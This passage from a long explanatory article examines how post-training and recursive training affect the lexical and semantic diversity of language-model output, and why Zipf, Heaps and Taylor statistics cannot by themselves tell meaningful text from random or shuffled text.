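The narrowing among correct answers makes a common way to improve accuracy less effective. The method is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, and it works best when the answers don't all share the same mistakes. On the algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49 per cent of the time. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse, and by 7 for Think.

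Stories and questions about values have no correct answers, so this method can't separate useful variety from errors in the responses. On PRISM, a set of questions that includes contested topics, both Think and Instruct retained only 22 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues consider this one of the more harmful losses because it could impose a single view where people legitimately disagree. They add that they can't tell from their scores which views disappeared.

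### Studies that seem to disagree

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026) compared model-written news with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The human articles changed little between those years. But newer, instruction-tuned models had less varied grammar than older models without instruction tuning, and their lexical diversity was lower still. This looks like the opposite of what happened in stories, where lexical diversity increased.

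Gude and colleagues analysed the texts with a formal grammar that sorts words into lexical types by how they combine with other words. These types are classes of words, not the distinct words that linguists count as types. "Give" and "send" behave alike in many sentences, for example, because both can take two objects. A text can therefore have a large vocabulary and still draw on few lexical types. News also leaves less room for variation than fiction. The two generations of models differ in more than instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show that tuning caused the decline.

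In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that instruction tuning is not responsible for the typical style of AI writing. He counted 24 markers of style, including bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each marker's frequency in model text by its frequency in human text. The average ratio showed no statistically significant difference between the base and instruction-tuned models in any of four pairs.

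| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |

In three of the four pairs, the average across markers more than doubled from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. But one or two markers can dominate these averages, which makes even large differences hard to establish, so a high p-value doesn't show that two models are the same. The instruction-tuned OLMo used headings about 2,100 times as often as human text did, and headings account for more than four fifths of its average. In the only pair where the average fell, "delve into" makes up about three fifths of the base model's average. The Mistral models are not a true pair, since the base model is version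 0.3 and the instruction-tuned one is version 0.2.

Even with better statistics, the study would not settle whether diversity falls, because it measures the average frequency of markers. That average is the same for a model that uses one heading in every essay and a model that uses ten headings in every tenth essay and none in the others. Mahapatra's results are compatible with a large loss of semantic diversity.

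Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, study the branching factor, the number of choices a model has for each next token. Post-training can reduce it to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Differences in this number multiply with every token. If it stayed at 12 for ten tokens, there would be about 62 billion equally likely openings, compared with about six if it stayed at 1.2.

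A model can have fewer choices at each step and still use more varied words. A model that always recited the same essay would have a branching factor of 1, the lowest possible value, however rich the essay's vocabulary. The branching factor also counts a choice between two synonyms the same as a choice between two plots, so it doesn't show which kind of diversity is missing.

Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that already exist in the base model. When they began a base model's answer with a few words in an assistant's style, its branching factor also dropped quickly. This would explain why the difference between base and post-trained models is often largest at the start of an answer.

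Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that base models become less certain about their own text. Sampling may explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which excludes many of the unlikely tokens that could send a text off course.

### What repeated training on model output removes

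Training models on the output of earlier models also reduces the diversity of their vocabulary. This loss of diversity is called model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* studied it over ten generations of LLaMA-2. The first generation was fine-tuned on 50,000 human-written passages and then wrote 50,000 new ones, which were used to train the next generation, and so on. Each generation started from the same base model, so changes could pass from one to the next only through the text.

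| Training text | Zipf exponent (α) | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages | 1.07 | 28,412 |
| Generation 5 | 0.93 | 19,863 |
| Generation 10 | 0.82 | 14,209 |
| Generation 10, best 70% kept each time | 0.97 | 22,847 |

In the last row, a larger model scored the passages on how well they conveyed information, and the researchers discarded the worst 30 per cent in every generation. This prevented much of the loss. Discarding a random 30 per cent did not help noticeably, and α ended at 0.84. Without filtering, Mistral 7B changed in the same way as LLaMA-2 and ended with an α of 0.86 and 15,347 distinct words.

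Rare words are vulnerable because a limited sample can miss them. If a word occurs twice per generation on average, the chance that a given generation omits it is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. Over ten generations, the chance that it goes missing at least once is about 77 per cent. In this experiment, a missing word could return, since every generation began with a base model that could already produce it. But training on text without the word makes the next model less likely to produce it. The researchers' sampling temperature of 0.8 also favoured more common alternatives.

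Rare grammar disappeared in much the same way. Among 50 sentence constructions, the rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of their original entropy, a measure of variety, after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Rhetorical questions were among the first constructions to disappear, while simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end. Uncommon irregular verbs became regular, so "wrung" became "wringed".

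Post-training is different because it normally starts from a base model with a large vocabulary and does not repeat this cycle ten times. Nothing in the Olmo 3 results suggests a comparable loss of words. Model collapse could still happen if developers trained later models mostly on assistants' output.

### Why fewer words can mean a flatter curve

The researchers treat the fall in α as a sign of lost rare words, although such a loss can also make a Zipf curve steeper. Suppose a text has six distinct words with counts of 600, 300, 200, 150, 120 and 100, which is a perfect Zipf curve with α = 1. The writer then stops using the three rarest words, and the other three fill their 370 places. The slope depends on which words fill them:

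| Words that fill the places | New counts | Slope from rank 1 to rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three, in proportion | 802, 401, 267 | 1.00 |
| Only the most common | 970, 300, 200 | 1.44 |
| Only the other two | 600, 485, 385 | 0.40 |

Repeated training probably works most like the last row, because a more common verb such as "twist" can replace "wring" in a sentence, but "the" can't. Words of middling frequency would then take most of the rare words' places, gain on the most common words and flatten the curve.

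A flatter curve can even make a vocabulary look richer. The entropy of a text's word frequencies is higher when the text has more distinct words or uses them more evenly. If the curves were exact power laws with the values in the table of generations, the human passages would have the same entropy as a text with about 700 equally common words. Generation 10 would match a text with about 3,400, although its actual vocabulary had halved. Real Zipf curves bend, so these are not realistic estimates, but they show that a lower α can accompany both a smaller vocabulary and a higher entropy.

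Lowering the temperature can also either raise or lower α. In Lippi and colleagues' Dickens experiment, low temperatures gave a steeper Zipf curve. After ten generations of repeated training, low temperatures gave a flatter curve, with an α of 0.74 when sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.89 at a temperature of 1.

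## Can meaningless text pass these tests?

Meaningless text can pass all of these tests. Random typing gives a Zipf exponent near 1, and a book with its words shuffled keeps its Zipf curve exactly and its vocabulary growth almost exactly. Both fail the tests that depend on word order, but a text with no sensible sentences can pass those too, for example a book whose words have been shuffled within each page.

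### Zipf's law from random typing

Mandelbrot showed in the early 1950s that typing at random produces a curve much like Zipf's. The psychologist George Miller later made the result famous with a story about monkeys chained to typewriters. Zipf had explained his law by a balance between the efforts of speakers and listeners. Since nobody would say the monkeys were seeking such a balance, Miller saw no reason to say it of human authors, and he concluded in 1965 that "Zipf was wrong" (quoted in Zanette, 2014, *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*).

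Suppose the typewriter has m letter keys and a space bar. Every word begins with a letter. After that, each keystroke is a space with probability p and otherwise any of the m letters with equal probability. A particular word of k letters then has probability

P = p (1 − p)^(k−1) / m^k

so each extra letter multiplies the probability by (1 − p)/m. All shorter words rank above the k-letter ones, and there are m^k words of k letters, so a k-letter word has a rank r of the order of m^k. This makes k roughly ln r / ln m, and hence

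P ∝ ((1 − p)/m)^(ln r / ln m) = r^(−α), with α = 1 + ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln m

For 26 letters and p = 0.18, α is about 1.06. (Zanette prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would put the exponent below 1.) The exponent is close to 1 because each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each one about 32 times rarer, so the two effects nearly balance.

| Letters | Possible words | Ranks | Expected count of each in 100,000 running words |
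|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 to 26 | 692 |
| 2 | 676 | 27 to 702 | 22 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 0.7 |

The curve is really a staircase, since all words of the same length are equally likely. Only its overall trend follows Zipf's law.

In *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, Berman (2025) correctly concludes that a Zipf curve in a model's output is no sign of linguistic competence. He also calls such curves "necessary consequences of very simple symbol-level assumptions", but neither people nor language models choose words by adding random letters until they reach a space. Random typing shows that Zipf's law doesn't require meaning, but it doesn't explain why meaningful texts follow the law.

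### Where random typing goes wrong

Random typing fails when one checks more than the slope. Zanette reports that *David Copperfield* has 363,128 running words, with an average length of 4.06 letters. Random typing has the same average when p is 0.246, and the formula above then predicts its other statistics.

| | *David Copperfield* | Random typing |
|---|---|---|
| Words of one letter | 7% | 25% |
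| Words of three letters | 22% | 14% |
| Occurrences of "the" | 13,763 | about 3 |
| Distinct words | 14,078 | about 171,000 |

In random typing, "the" is no more likely than "thq". Any string of letters can be a word, whereas English uses only a small fraction of them, so random typing produces about twelve times as many distinct words as Dickens did. Berman calculates the length beyond which most words occur only once. In a million characters typed with p = 0.18, that length is three letters, whereas a novel often repeats much longer words.

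A 2014 review by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi raises two further objections. Berman cites it for the point that the frequency of real words doesn't fall exponentially with length, as the frequency of randomly typed words does. *Proper Interpretation of Heaps' and Zipf's Laws* (Kim, 2025) mentions the review's finding that the names of the months, or of the planets, follow a power law among themselves. Random typing would make "March" and "April" equally common because both have five letters, but how often people write each name depends on how often they have reason to mention that month.

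Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, add that if random typing explained the law, the law should also hold within each part of speech. It doesn't hold for nouns alone, for example.

One of Zanette's objections is weaker. The formula makes α depend on the size of the alphabet, and he points out that real languages show no such dependence. But going from the 26 letters of English to the 21 of Latin would change α only from 1.061 to 1.065, too little to detect.

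Random typing doesn't reproduce the word distribution of real text, even with realistic letter frequencies. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compared ten English books with random texts of the same length in words. In one version all characters were equally likely, in another only the space had a realistic probability, and in a third both the space and the letters did. For each text, the study calculated the number of distinct words and the mean and standard deviation of the ranks. In every comparison, the book was at least 36 standard deviations from the average random text. Realistic letter frequencies smoothed the staircase in the rank distribution, but humps remained among the common words and long flat steps among the rare ones.

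Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg suggest that Zipf's law might therefore be a fundamental law of language after all. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because texts this long fail strict tests of almost any simple formula. Altmann and Gerlach found that ten books also failed a strict test of Zipf's law itself. The full curve does distinguish books from random typing, but most studies of language models report only an exponent, and an exponent of 1.06 is consistent with human writing.

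### Heaps' law fits random typing better than it fits books

Bernhardsson, Baek and Minnhagen (2011), in *A Paradoxical Property of the Monkey Book*, found that random typing follows Heaps' law almost perfectly, while real novels follow it only roughly. On a log-log plot, the vocabulary of a randomly typed book grows along a straight line with slope β = 1/α, while the vocabulary of *Moby Dick* grows along a bent line. For a simulation with four letters, the formula predicted an exponent of 0.86, which the simulated text matched.

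The staircase causes this difference. Each step has a fixed ratio to the one before, so a longer text has more steps of the same kind and the frequency distribution keeps its overall shape, whereas a smooth distribution like that of a real book changes shape as the text grows.

A straight line on a Heaps plot is therefore not evidence that a text is natural. The exponent is more useful here than it is for Zipf's law. With 26 letters and p = 0.18, β is 0.94, which is higher than most values measured for human text. The smallest GPT-Neo model also produced many non-words, which raised its exponent to 0.79.

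### Shuffled books

Shuffled text is a harder baseline because its words are real. Bernhardsson and colleagues found almost the same bent vocabulary curve for *Moby Dick* before and after shuffling. Kim derives both Zipf's and Heaps' laws from the assumption that every word is spread evenly through the text, as it is in a shuffled book, although "whale" is not spread evenly through *Moby Dick*.

The laws that depend on word order do detect shuffling, even when every sentence stays intact. Zanette describes an experiment by Werner Ebeling and Alexander Neiman, who counted each letter and punctuation mark in stretches of text of increasing length and measured how much the counts varied. Converted to H, their results were 0.85 for a German Bible, 0.62 for *Moby Dick* and 0.59 for Grimm's fairy tales. After they shuffled the sentences, H fell to about 0.5.

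These tests can't detect shuffling on a smaller scale. Suppose we cut *Moby Dick* into pages of 281 words and shuffle the words within each page, so that no sentence survives. The standard test of Taylor's law uses segments of 5,620 words, which is exactly 20 pages. Each segment therefore contains every word as many times as before, and ζ stays exactly the same. The vocabulary accumulated by the end of each page is also the same, and correlations over distances much longer than a page hardly change.

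| Source | Zipf's law | Heaps' law | Taylor exponent (ζ) | Long-range correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typing | roughly, in steps | yes, with β near 1 | 0.50 | none |
| Book with all its words shuffled | same as the book | nearly the same | 0.50 | none |
| Book with sentences or ten-word blocks shuffled | same | nearly the same | about 0.50 | little or none |
| Book with words shuffled within pages | same | nearly the same | same | same beyond a few pages |
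| Random words from changing topics | can match | can match | above 0.50 | depends on how long topics last |

### A random source with topics

The topics in the page-shuffled book come from Melville, but a program can also make up its own. It can pick a topic, draw words independently from that topic's list for a while, and then pick another topic. "The" has the same probability in every topic, while "harpoon" is common in one and absent from the rest. The average probabilities can follow any Zipf curve, and ζ is above 0.5 because the topic words cluster.

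How long the topics last determines whether this text has long-range correlation. Two words s positions apart are related only if they belong to the same stretch on one topic. If the program changes topic with a probability of 1 in 500 at each word, the chance that both words are in the same stretch is (499/500)^s, which is 37 per cent at 500 words and 0.005 per cent at 5,000. This decay is exponential, so the text fails the test for long-range correlation.

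It passes if the lengths of the stretches vary enough. Let the share of stretches longer than L words fall as L^(−a), with a between 1 and 2. The chance that two positions are in the same stretch is then proportional to the sum of this share over all lengths beyond s, which gives

C(s) ∝ s^(−(a − 1))

With a = 1.6, the correlation decays as s^(−0.6) and H is 0.7, as in many books. The program produces only lists of words, with no grammar and no reason for one topic to follow another.

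A program without topics can still make words cluster if it copies mostly from the last few hundred words of its text. Copying from anywhere in the text so far is not enough. The Simon process does this and follows Zipf's law, but *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* lists it among the sources without the long memory of natural language.

Random grammars can also generate meaningless text that passes some of these tests. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, a grammar has hidden symbols, and each rule replaces one of them with two others or with a visible word. The rule weights are random, so the grammar encodes no meaning, yet typical grammars produce text that follows Zipf's and Heaps' laws. If each sentence grows from its own tree, nothing connects one sentence to the next, and the text should fail the tests of order. By contrast, Kühn and Rosenow's artificial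 language had power-law correlation because one tree covered the whole text.

### Does any hidden variable produce Zipf's law?

Random typing, topics and grammars all involve a hidden variable that affects which words appear but isn't recorded in the word counts. Some researchers think such variables explain why Zipf's law is so common.

If α is 1 in Zipf's law, the words ranked 11 to 20 together make up almost the same share of a text as those ranked 101 to 200, or 1,001 to 2,000. A word picked at random from the text is therefore about as likely to be rare as common. *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) proves that the law holds exactly over a range of frequencies if the frequency of a word picked this way has a flat distribution on a logarithmic scale, and approximately if the distribution is broad but not flat.

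Mixing several narrow distributions can produce a broad one. English has a few conjunctions, all common, and many nouns, most of them rare. Neither group follows Zipf's law alone, but all the parts of speech together do. Aitchison and colleagues calculated that part of speech accounts for 58 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of word frequency. In random typing, the hidden variable is word length rather than part of speech. If all the typed words have the same length, their frequencies differ only by chance, and Zanette shows that Zipf's law disappears.

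Schwab and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, make the stronger claim that Zipf's law is a universal result of averaging over hidden variables. Their analysis concerns observations with many components, such as the activity of many nerve cells at once, and Aitchison and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to single words. Aitchison and colleagues claim only that hidden variables can produce the law. To do so, the variable has to change the typical frequency over a wide range, without large gaps.

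They give a counterexample with nerve cells arranged in a ring, each responding most strongly to its preferred direction. Changing the direction changes which cells are active but barely changes how predictable the whole pattern is, so Zipf's law doesn't appear. Topics can behave similarly. If a text moves from whaling to farming and replaces "harpoon" with an equally common "plough", mixing the two topics makes both words rarer by the same factor and leaves the slope among topic words unchanged. So although the program with changing topics needs those topics in order to pass the Taylor test, its Zipf curve can come entirely from the frequencies we give the words.

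A hidden variable can also exist without being the cause of Zipf's law. Aitchison and colleagues examined antibody sequences from 14 zebrafish. Sequence length, the obvious candidate, explained less than half of the variance in 12 of the fish, and Zipf's law held even among sequences of equal length. In their 2014 paper, they note that the law doesn't require a hidden variable, because one can list items in any order and assign them probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

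For language, part of speech leaves 42 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the calculation doesn't explain why conjunctions are common and nouns rare. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf’s law*, simulated word choice and found that word classes of different sizes produced the law only when meanings were also specific enough to tell things apart but general enough to reuse. This suggests that meaning helps to shape the Zipf curve of human text, even though other sources can produce a similar curve without it.

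### What a pass or a failure shows

If text sampled from a model at a temperature of 1 genuinely fails a test, some of the model's probabilities are wrong. A pass is only evidence that the text didn't come from a source that would have failed, so the model's probabilities could still be wrong.

Suppose that 95 per cent of human texts pass a test. If 95 per cent of shuffled texts also pass, a pass does not help us tell human-like text from shuffled text. If only 5 per cent of shuffled texts pass, a pass makes the odds of human-like rather than shuffled text 19 times higher. But this comparison does not cover a third kind of source whose texts also pass.

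A text with a good Zipf curve is therefore less likely to have come from SeqGAN, which has a tiny vocabulary, but it could still be a shuffled book or the output of the network trained on Dickens, which matched his exponents at a temperature where its sentences made little sense. A Taylor exponent of 0.58 is evidence against a shuffled book and against models that generate each sentence separately, but not against a page-shuffled book, which a simple count of common phrases would detect. Tests are more informative in combination, especially if they cover different distances, but for any short list of statistics, someone could probably build a meaningless source that matches them all.

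A failed test is informative only if the measurement is sound. The model and human texts need to be of the same length and kind, counted in the same way, and numerous enough to separate a real difference from ordinary variation. Altmann and Gerlach argue that a statistical law can be properly tested only with a model of how texts arise, because only such a model can predict how far individual texts will stray from the law. Even a real difference need not be a defect, since human texts also differ from each other. Dictionaries, for example, have higher Taylor exponents than novels.

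## How far can a measured exponent be trusted?

Two exponents are comparable only if they were measured in the same way, on texts of the same kind and length. Published Zipf exponents for *Moby Dick* alone range from 0.97 to 1.38, mostly because researchers fitted the curve differently. That range is about twice the largest gap between human and model text in the nine retrieval datasets. Heaps exponents for human text vary even more.

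### Why human Heaps exponents differ so much

| Human text | Heaps exponent | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|
| Seven long books, Russian versions | 0.92 | positions inside each book |
| Seven long books, average of five languages | 0.86 | positions inside each book |
| Seven long books, English versions | 0.81 | positions inside each book |
| 50,000 English Wikipedia articles | 0.74 | whole articles of different lengths |
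| 3,034 Gutenberg books | 0.54 | whole books of different lengths |

Mikhaylovskiy, whose values are in the first three rows, traced each book's vocabulary curve from the first word and fitted a line to it. Mazzolini and colleagues instead plotted one point per text, its length against its number of distinct words, and fitted a line through the points.

These methods give different results because vocabulary curves bend. The example text in the first section has 2,000 distinct words after 10,000 running words. If its vocabulary then grows with an exponent of 0.6, it has about 7,960 distinct words at 100,000. Books that end at various points along this stretch would lie on a line with a slope of 0.6. But a line from the first word to the last has a slope of log 7,960 / log 100,000, or 0.78, because it includes the steep beginning. Wikipedia articles are much shorter than books, so most end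 while the curve is still steep. This probably explains much of the difference between 0.74 and 0.54.

The mix of texts also affects the exponent. If the longest books in a collection use plainer language, a fit across books gives a lower exponent than a fit within any one of them. Kim compared 20 titles of academic articles from one field with 20 from random fields, and the unrelated titles had the higher exponent. The sample is tiny, but longer texts would probably show the same pattern, since each new subject brings its own words.

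Part of the spread comes from grammar. Russian words take many endings, and each form counts as a distinct word, so a Russian translation of a book has a higher exponent than an English one.

### The effect of length

The Zipf curve also changes with length. Dębowski (2025), in *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models*, shows this by taking the law literally. Suppose that a text has v distinct words and that their counts are v, v/2, v/3 and so on, rounded down, so that the rarest words occur once. The counts then add up to about v(ln v + 0.15), and the share of the most common word is

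1 / (ln v + 0.15)

Under the exact law, the most common word's share of the text falls as the vocabulary grows. In real English that share is fairly stable, and Dębowski takes it to be a tenth. The law gives a tenth only when the vocabulary is about 18,900 words, which corresponds to a text of about 189,000 running words. (He prints a length of about 84,000, apparently because he used a base-10 logarithm in the last step.) Shorter and longer texts therefore have to depart from the exact law, whether a person or a model wrote them.

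The literal law also predicts that half of all distinct words occur only once. In texts up to the length of a novel, the real proportion falls as the text gets longer, and in very large collections it rises again. Dębowski adds that the rare end of the curve is steeper in a large collection by a single author than in a mixture of many authors. This complicates comparisons between one model and many human writers, because a thousand answers from one model are in some ways a single-author collection. Part of the steeper tail that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be what any single writer would produce. A large body of work by one person would make a useful second baseline, but none of the comparisons of Zipf exponents in pooled text included one.

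Simple measures of lexical variety can be badly misleading when texts differ in length. Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations*, calculated the ratio of distinct words to running words in film dialogue. It was 0.64 for single scenes (156 words on average) and 0.24 for all the dialogue in a film (5,122 words on average). They interpret the higher value as greater lexical diversity and suggest that varied words help the audience tell plot points apart. But their own Heaps exponent, also 0.64, implies that the ratio should fall with text length n in proportion to n^(−0.36). Greater length alone would then reduce it from 0.64 to about 0.18. The observed fall is smaller than that, so the higher ratio for scenes needs no special explanation.

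The obvious remedy is to cut human and model texts to the same number of running words, but then one cannot fit Heaps' law across the texts, because estimating the slope requires texts of different lengths. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on Romanian language models, gives no exponent for its books and parliamentary transcripts for this reason. Instead, one has to follow vocabulary growth inside each text or compare the total number of distinct words in each.

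Cutting texts to the same length also limits the conclusion to that length, as with the 400-token passages used for the Hurst exponent. If the texts aren't cut, a measured difference between them can come entirely from their lengths. Mikhaylovskiy's ratio R has this problem if he compared whole novels with much shorter model texts.

### Differences between kinds of human text

Fehr and colleagues also analysed 1,655 video calls between strangers. The calls averaged 5,563 words, close to the length of a film's dialogue, so the calls and films are fairly comparable.

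| | Video calls | Whole films | Film scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average running words | 5,563 | 5,122 | 156 |
| Distinct words per running word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Heaps exponent | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The exponents of calls and films are almost equal, but the films use more distinct words, roughly 1,230 against 950 on average. This is possible because Heaps' law has two parameters, k and β. A vocabulary that is larger by the same factor at every text length raises k but does not change β. A model could therefore match the human exponent and still have a much smaller vocabulary.

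Calls and films also differ in the kinds of word that drive vocabulary growth. The exponent for nouns is above the overall value in all three sets and highest in the calls. Interjections such as "yeah" and "wow" make up 11 per cent of the running words in the calls and only 3 per cent in the films, but films introduce new ones at a higher rate. The overall exponent does not show any of this. Comparing exponents by part of speech might also reveal differences between models and people that the overall value does not show.

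Speech seems to have lower exponents than writing. Dębowski gives usual values of about 0.8 for text and 0.6 for spoken language. Tests of a chat assistant should therefore compare its output with human conversation rather than with novels.

The conversation study also shows how much a fit can depend on the range of data. Fehr and colleagues chose the range by eye, and separately for some of the analyses. They report a standard error of 0.0001 for the exponent of the calls. But when they divided the calls into those with few and those with many interjections, the exponents were 0.68 and 0.67, both above the 0.65 for all the calls. For film scenes, the two groups had exponents of 0.75 and 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the whole set. Different ranges are a likely reason for these differences, but whatever the cause, the uncertainty is hundreds of times larger than the reported standard error.

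### Which words a fit follows

The oldest way to estimate a Zipf exponent is to draw the curve on a log-log plot and fit a straight line by least squares. This assumes that every point has an independent error of the same size, which is wrong for word counts. A word that occurs once could easily have occurred twice, doubling its count, while the count for "the" is accurate to within a few per cent.

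Statisticians generally prefer maximum likelihood, which Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman made standard for power laws with a much-used recipe in 2009. One chooses the exponent that makes the observations most probable, which still leaves open what counts as an observation. Altmann and Gerlach fitted ten books in three ways, and these are five of them:

| Book | Maximum likelihood, ranks | Maximum likelihood, frequencies | Straight line |
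|---|---|---|---|
| *Ulysses* | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| *Moby Dick* | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 1.21 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| *Don Quixote* | 1.21 | 1.70 | 1.38 |

In the first column, each running word is an observation, represented by its rank. Common words make up most of the running words, so they determine the result. In the second column, each distinct word is an observation, represented by the number of times it occurs. A word that occurs once then has the same weight as "the", so rare words dominate. Rare words also dominate straight-line fits such as Massaro's. Grouping the ranks into bins of equal width on the logarithmic scale before fitting the line gives common and rare words more equal weight.

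The books look almost identical in the first column and very different in the second. It would be tempting to conclude that all writers use common words in the same way, but the near-constant value is partly a product of the formula. Altmann and Gerlach let the ranks run to infinity, so the probability of rank r is

P(r; α) = r^(−α) / (1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …)

The sum in the denominator is finite only if α is above 1, so this method can't return a value of 1 or less. A text that followed Zipf's law perfectly with α = 1 would get about 1.20 if it had 15,000 distinct words and 1.18 if it had 30,000. These are the values in the table's first column, so that column is compatible with an exponent of 1 in every book.

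Maximum likelihood also has practical problems. Mikhaylovskiy found that his estimates changed with the starting value of the search, so he went back to least squares, applied to cumulative counts, and got an exponent of 0.97 for *Moby Dick*.

Studies of generative models have used all these methods. Massaro fitted straight lines, and Bentley and colleagues used maximum likelihood. Each study fitted human and model text the same way, so whether the model's exponent is higher or lower than the human one is informative about the words that most influence the fit. But the methods differ between studies, so the exponents from one can't serve as a human baseline for another.

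### Ranks and frequencies from the same counts

A Zipf plot uses each count twice, for a word's frequency and for its rank. Sorting turns random variation into a downward slope. Suppose 100 words are equally common, and each is expected to occur 10 times on average in a text. By chance, the most frequent will occur about 18 times and the least frequent about 3. Sorted by count, the words form a smoothly falling curve, although the true curve is flat.

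Taking ranks and frequencies from the same words makes the fit look better than it is. Altmann and Gerlach expect this bias to matter little in large samples, because it mainly affects the rarest words, which contribute little to a fit by ranks. It should matter more when fitting a straight line, because those words dominate the fit. Randomly splitting the running words into two halves and taking ranks from one and frequencies from the other avoids the problem.

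### Why strict tests reject the laws

To test whether a text follows Zipf's law, researchers usually fit the exponent and measure the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. They then generate many artificial texts from the fitted law. The p-value is the share of artificial texts with a larger gap than the real text. All ten books failed this test with p-values below 0.0001, although the straight-line fits had R² values of 0.97 or 0.98. A high R² shows that the line follows the points closely, which can happen even when the text doesn't follow the law.

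Words cluster in real books, but each word in the artificial texts is drawn independently. Word frequencies in real texts therefore deviate further from their underlying values than those in artificial texts, so a real text could fail the test even if the law were exactly right.

Treating words as independent also makes error bars too narrow. If clustering leaves a text with only as much information as a tenth as many independent words, the true standard error is √10 times the calculated one, or about three times as large. A common correction is to keep only words far enough apart to be independent. Altmann and Gerlach point out that this fails for books, because long-range correlation means that no distance is far enough.

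Sample size also affects whether a law passes a statistical test. No simple formula describes language exactly, so every one of them fails once the sample is large enough. Suppose a law predicts a share of 1.02 per cent for a word whose true share is 1 per cent. In 10,000 independent words, the law predicts 102 occurrences and the actual count would be about 100, give or take 10, so the error would be undetectable. In 100 million words, the predicted and actual counts would differ by about 20,000, which is 20 standard deviations. Altmann argues that the long disputes over such laws come mostly from methods and interpretations of this kind rather than from new findings. Similarly, a tiny gap between human and model text will be statistically significant if both collections are large, so the size of the gap matters more than its p-value.

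### Surrogate data

Artificial data made to test a hypothesis are called surrogates. The simplest are made by shuffling the text. Others are drawn from a fitted law, but these test only one value of the exponent, which may be wrong. *Non-parametric power-law surrogates* (Moore, Yan and Altmann, 2022) gives an example with 1,024 numbers from a true power law, where each number depended on the one before. The usual fit was noticeably off, and the data were hard to distinguish from a log-normal distribution, which is not a power law.

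One method generates surrogate data without estimating the exponent. Whatever the exponent, a power law makes two sets of numbers equally likely if they have the same size and the same product, as 6, 2 and 5 do with 3, 4 and 5. The method therefore breaks the observed numbers into their prime factors and randomly recombines the factors into a new set of the same size. Each new set is a fair example of what a power law could have produced. The method can also preserve some of the short-range order of the original data.

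Moore and Altmann (2026), in *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*, extended the idea to other distributions and used it to study word clustering in Darwin's *The Voyage of the Beagle*. If a word occurs at random, the gaps between its uses follow an exponential distribution, whose likelihood depends only on the sum of the gaps. The program therefore makes a surrogate by repeatedly picking two gaps, say 40 and 60 words, and replacing them with a random pair that also adds up to 100. For each of the 1,000 most common words, Moore and Altmann compared the burstiness of the real gaps (standard deviation divided by mean) with that of 999 surrogates.

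Among words with 30 gaps, "interest" had a burstiness near 1, as expected for random placement. "Strait" was far above 1, because Darwin writes about straits in only some parts of the voyage. "Chapter" was far below 1, because it opens every chapter and the chapters have similar lengths. The test gave low p-values for words whose burstiness was far from 1 in either direction. But for words with the same burstiness, the p-value also fell as the number of gaps rose. Longer texts will tend to have more words with statistically significant clustering, so a count of such words can't be used to compare a novel with a short model text.

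The choice of test statistic also matters. In data on Australian bushfires, the usual goodness-of-fit test rarely rejected a log-normal distribution more often than expected by chance. A test on the largest fire did reject it, because the distribution predicted far bigger fires than occurred. Likewise, a Zipf fit can look good overall and still be wrong about the rarest words, where many studies expect language models to differ from people.

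*A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* offers a stricter baseline than shuffling for laws that depend on word order. The method generates random numbers with the same Hurst exponent as the text, then replaces them with words so that each word occurs exactly as often as in the original. The resulting sequence is meaningless but has the same Zipf curve and Hurst exponent as the original. If another measure gives the same value for the text and the surrogate, it has detected nothing beyond those two properties.

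### The effect of tokenisation

Counting tokens instead of words can move the Zipf exponent towards 1. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, studied byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a model's vocabulary. It starts with single characters and merges the most frequent adjacent pair, such as "t" and "h", into a new token, then repeats this thousands of times. On a collection of film reviews, the exponent fitted to the tokens came closer to 1 as the number of merges grew.

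The merging process helps cause this. Each merge moves occurrences from two common tokens to a new, rarer one, so a ranking of a few dozen characters gradually grows into a long one with a tail. Berman and Stapleton also cite the formula for random typing, whose exponent approaches 1 as the alphabet grows, but they acknowledge that this argument is incomplete.

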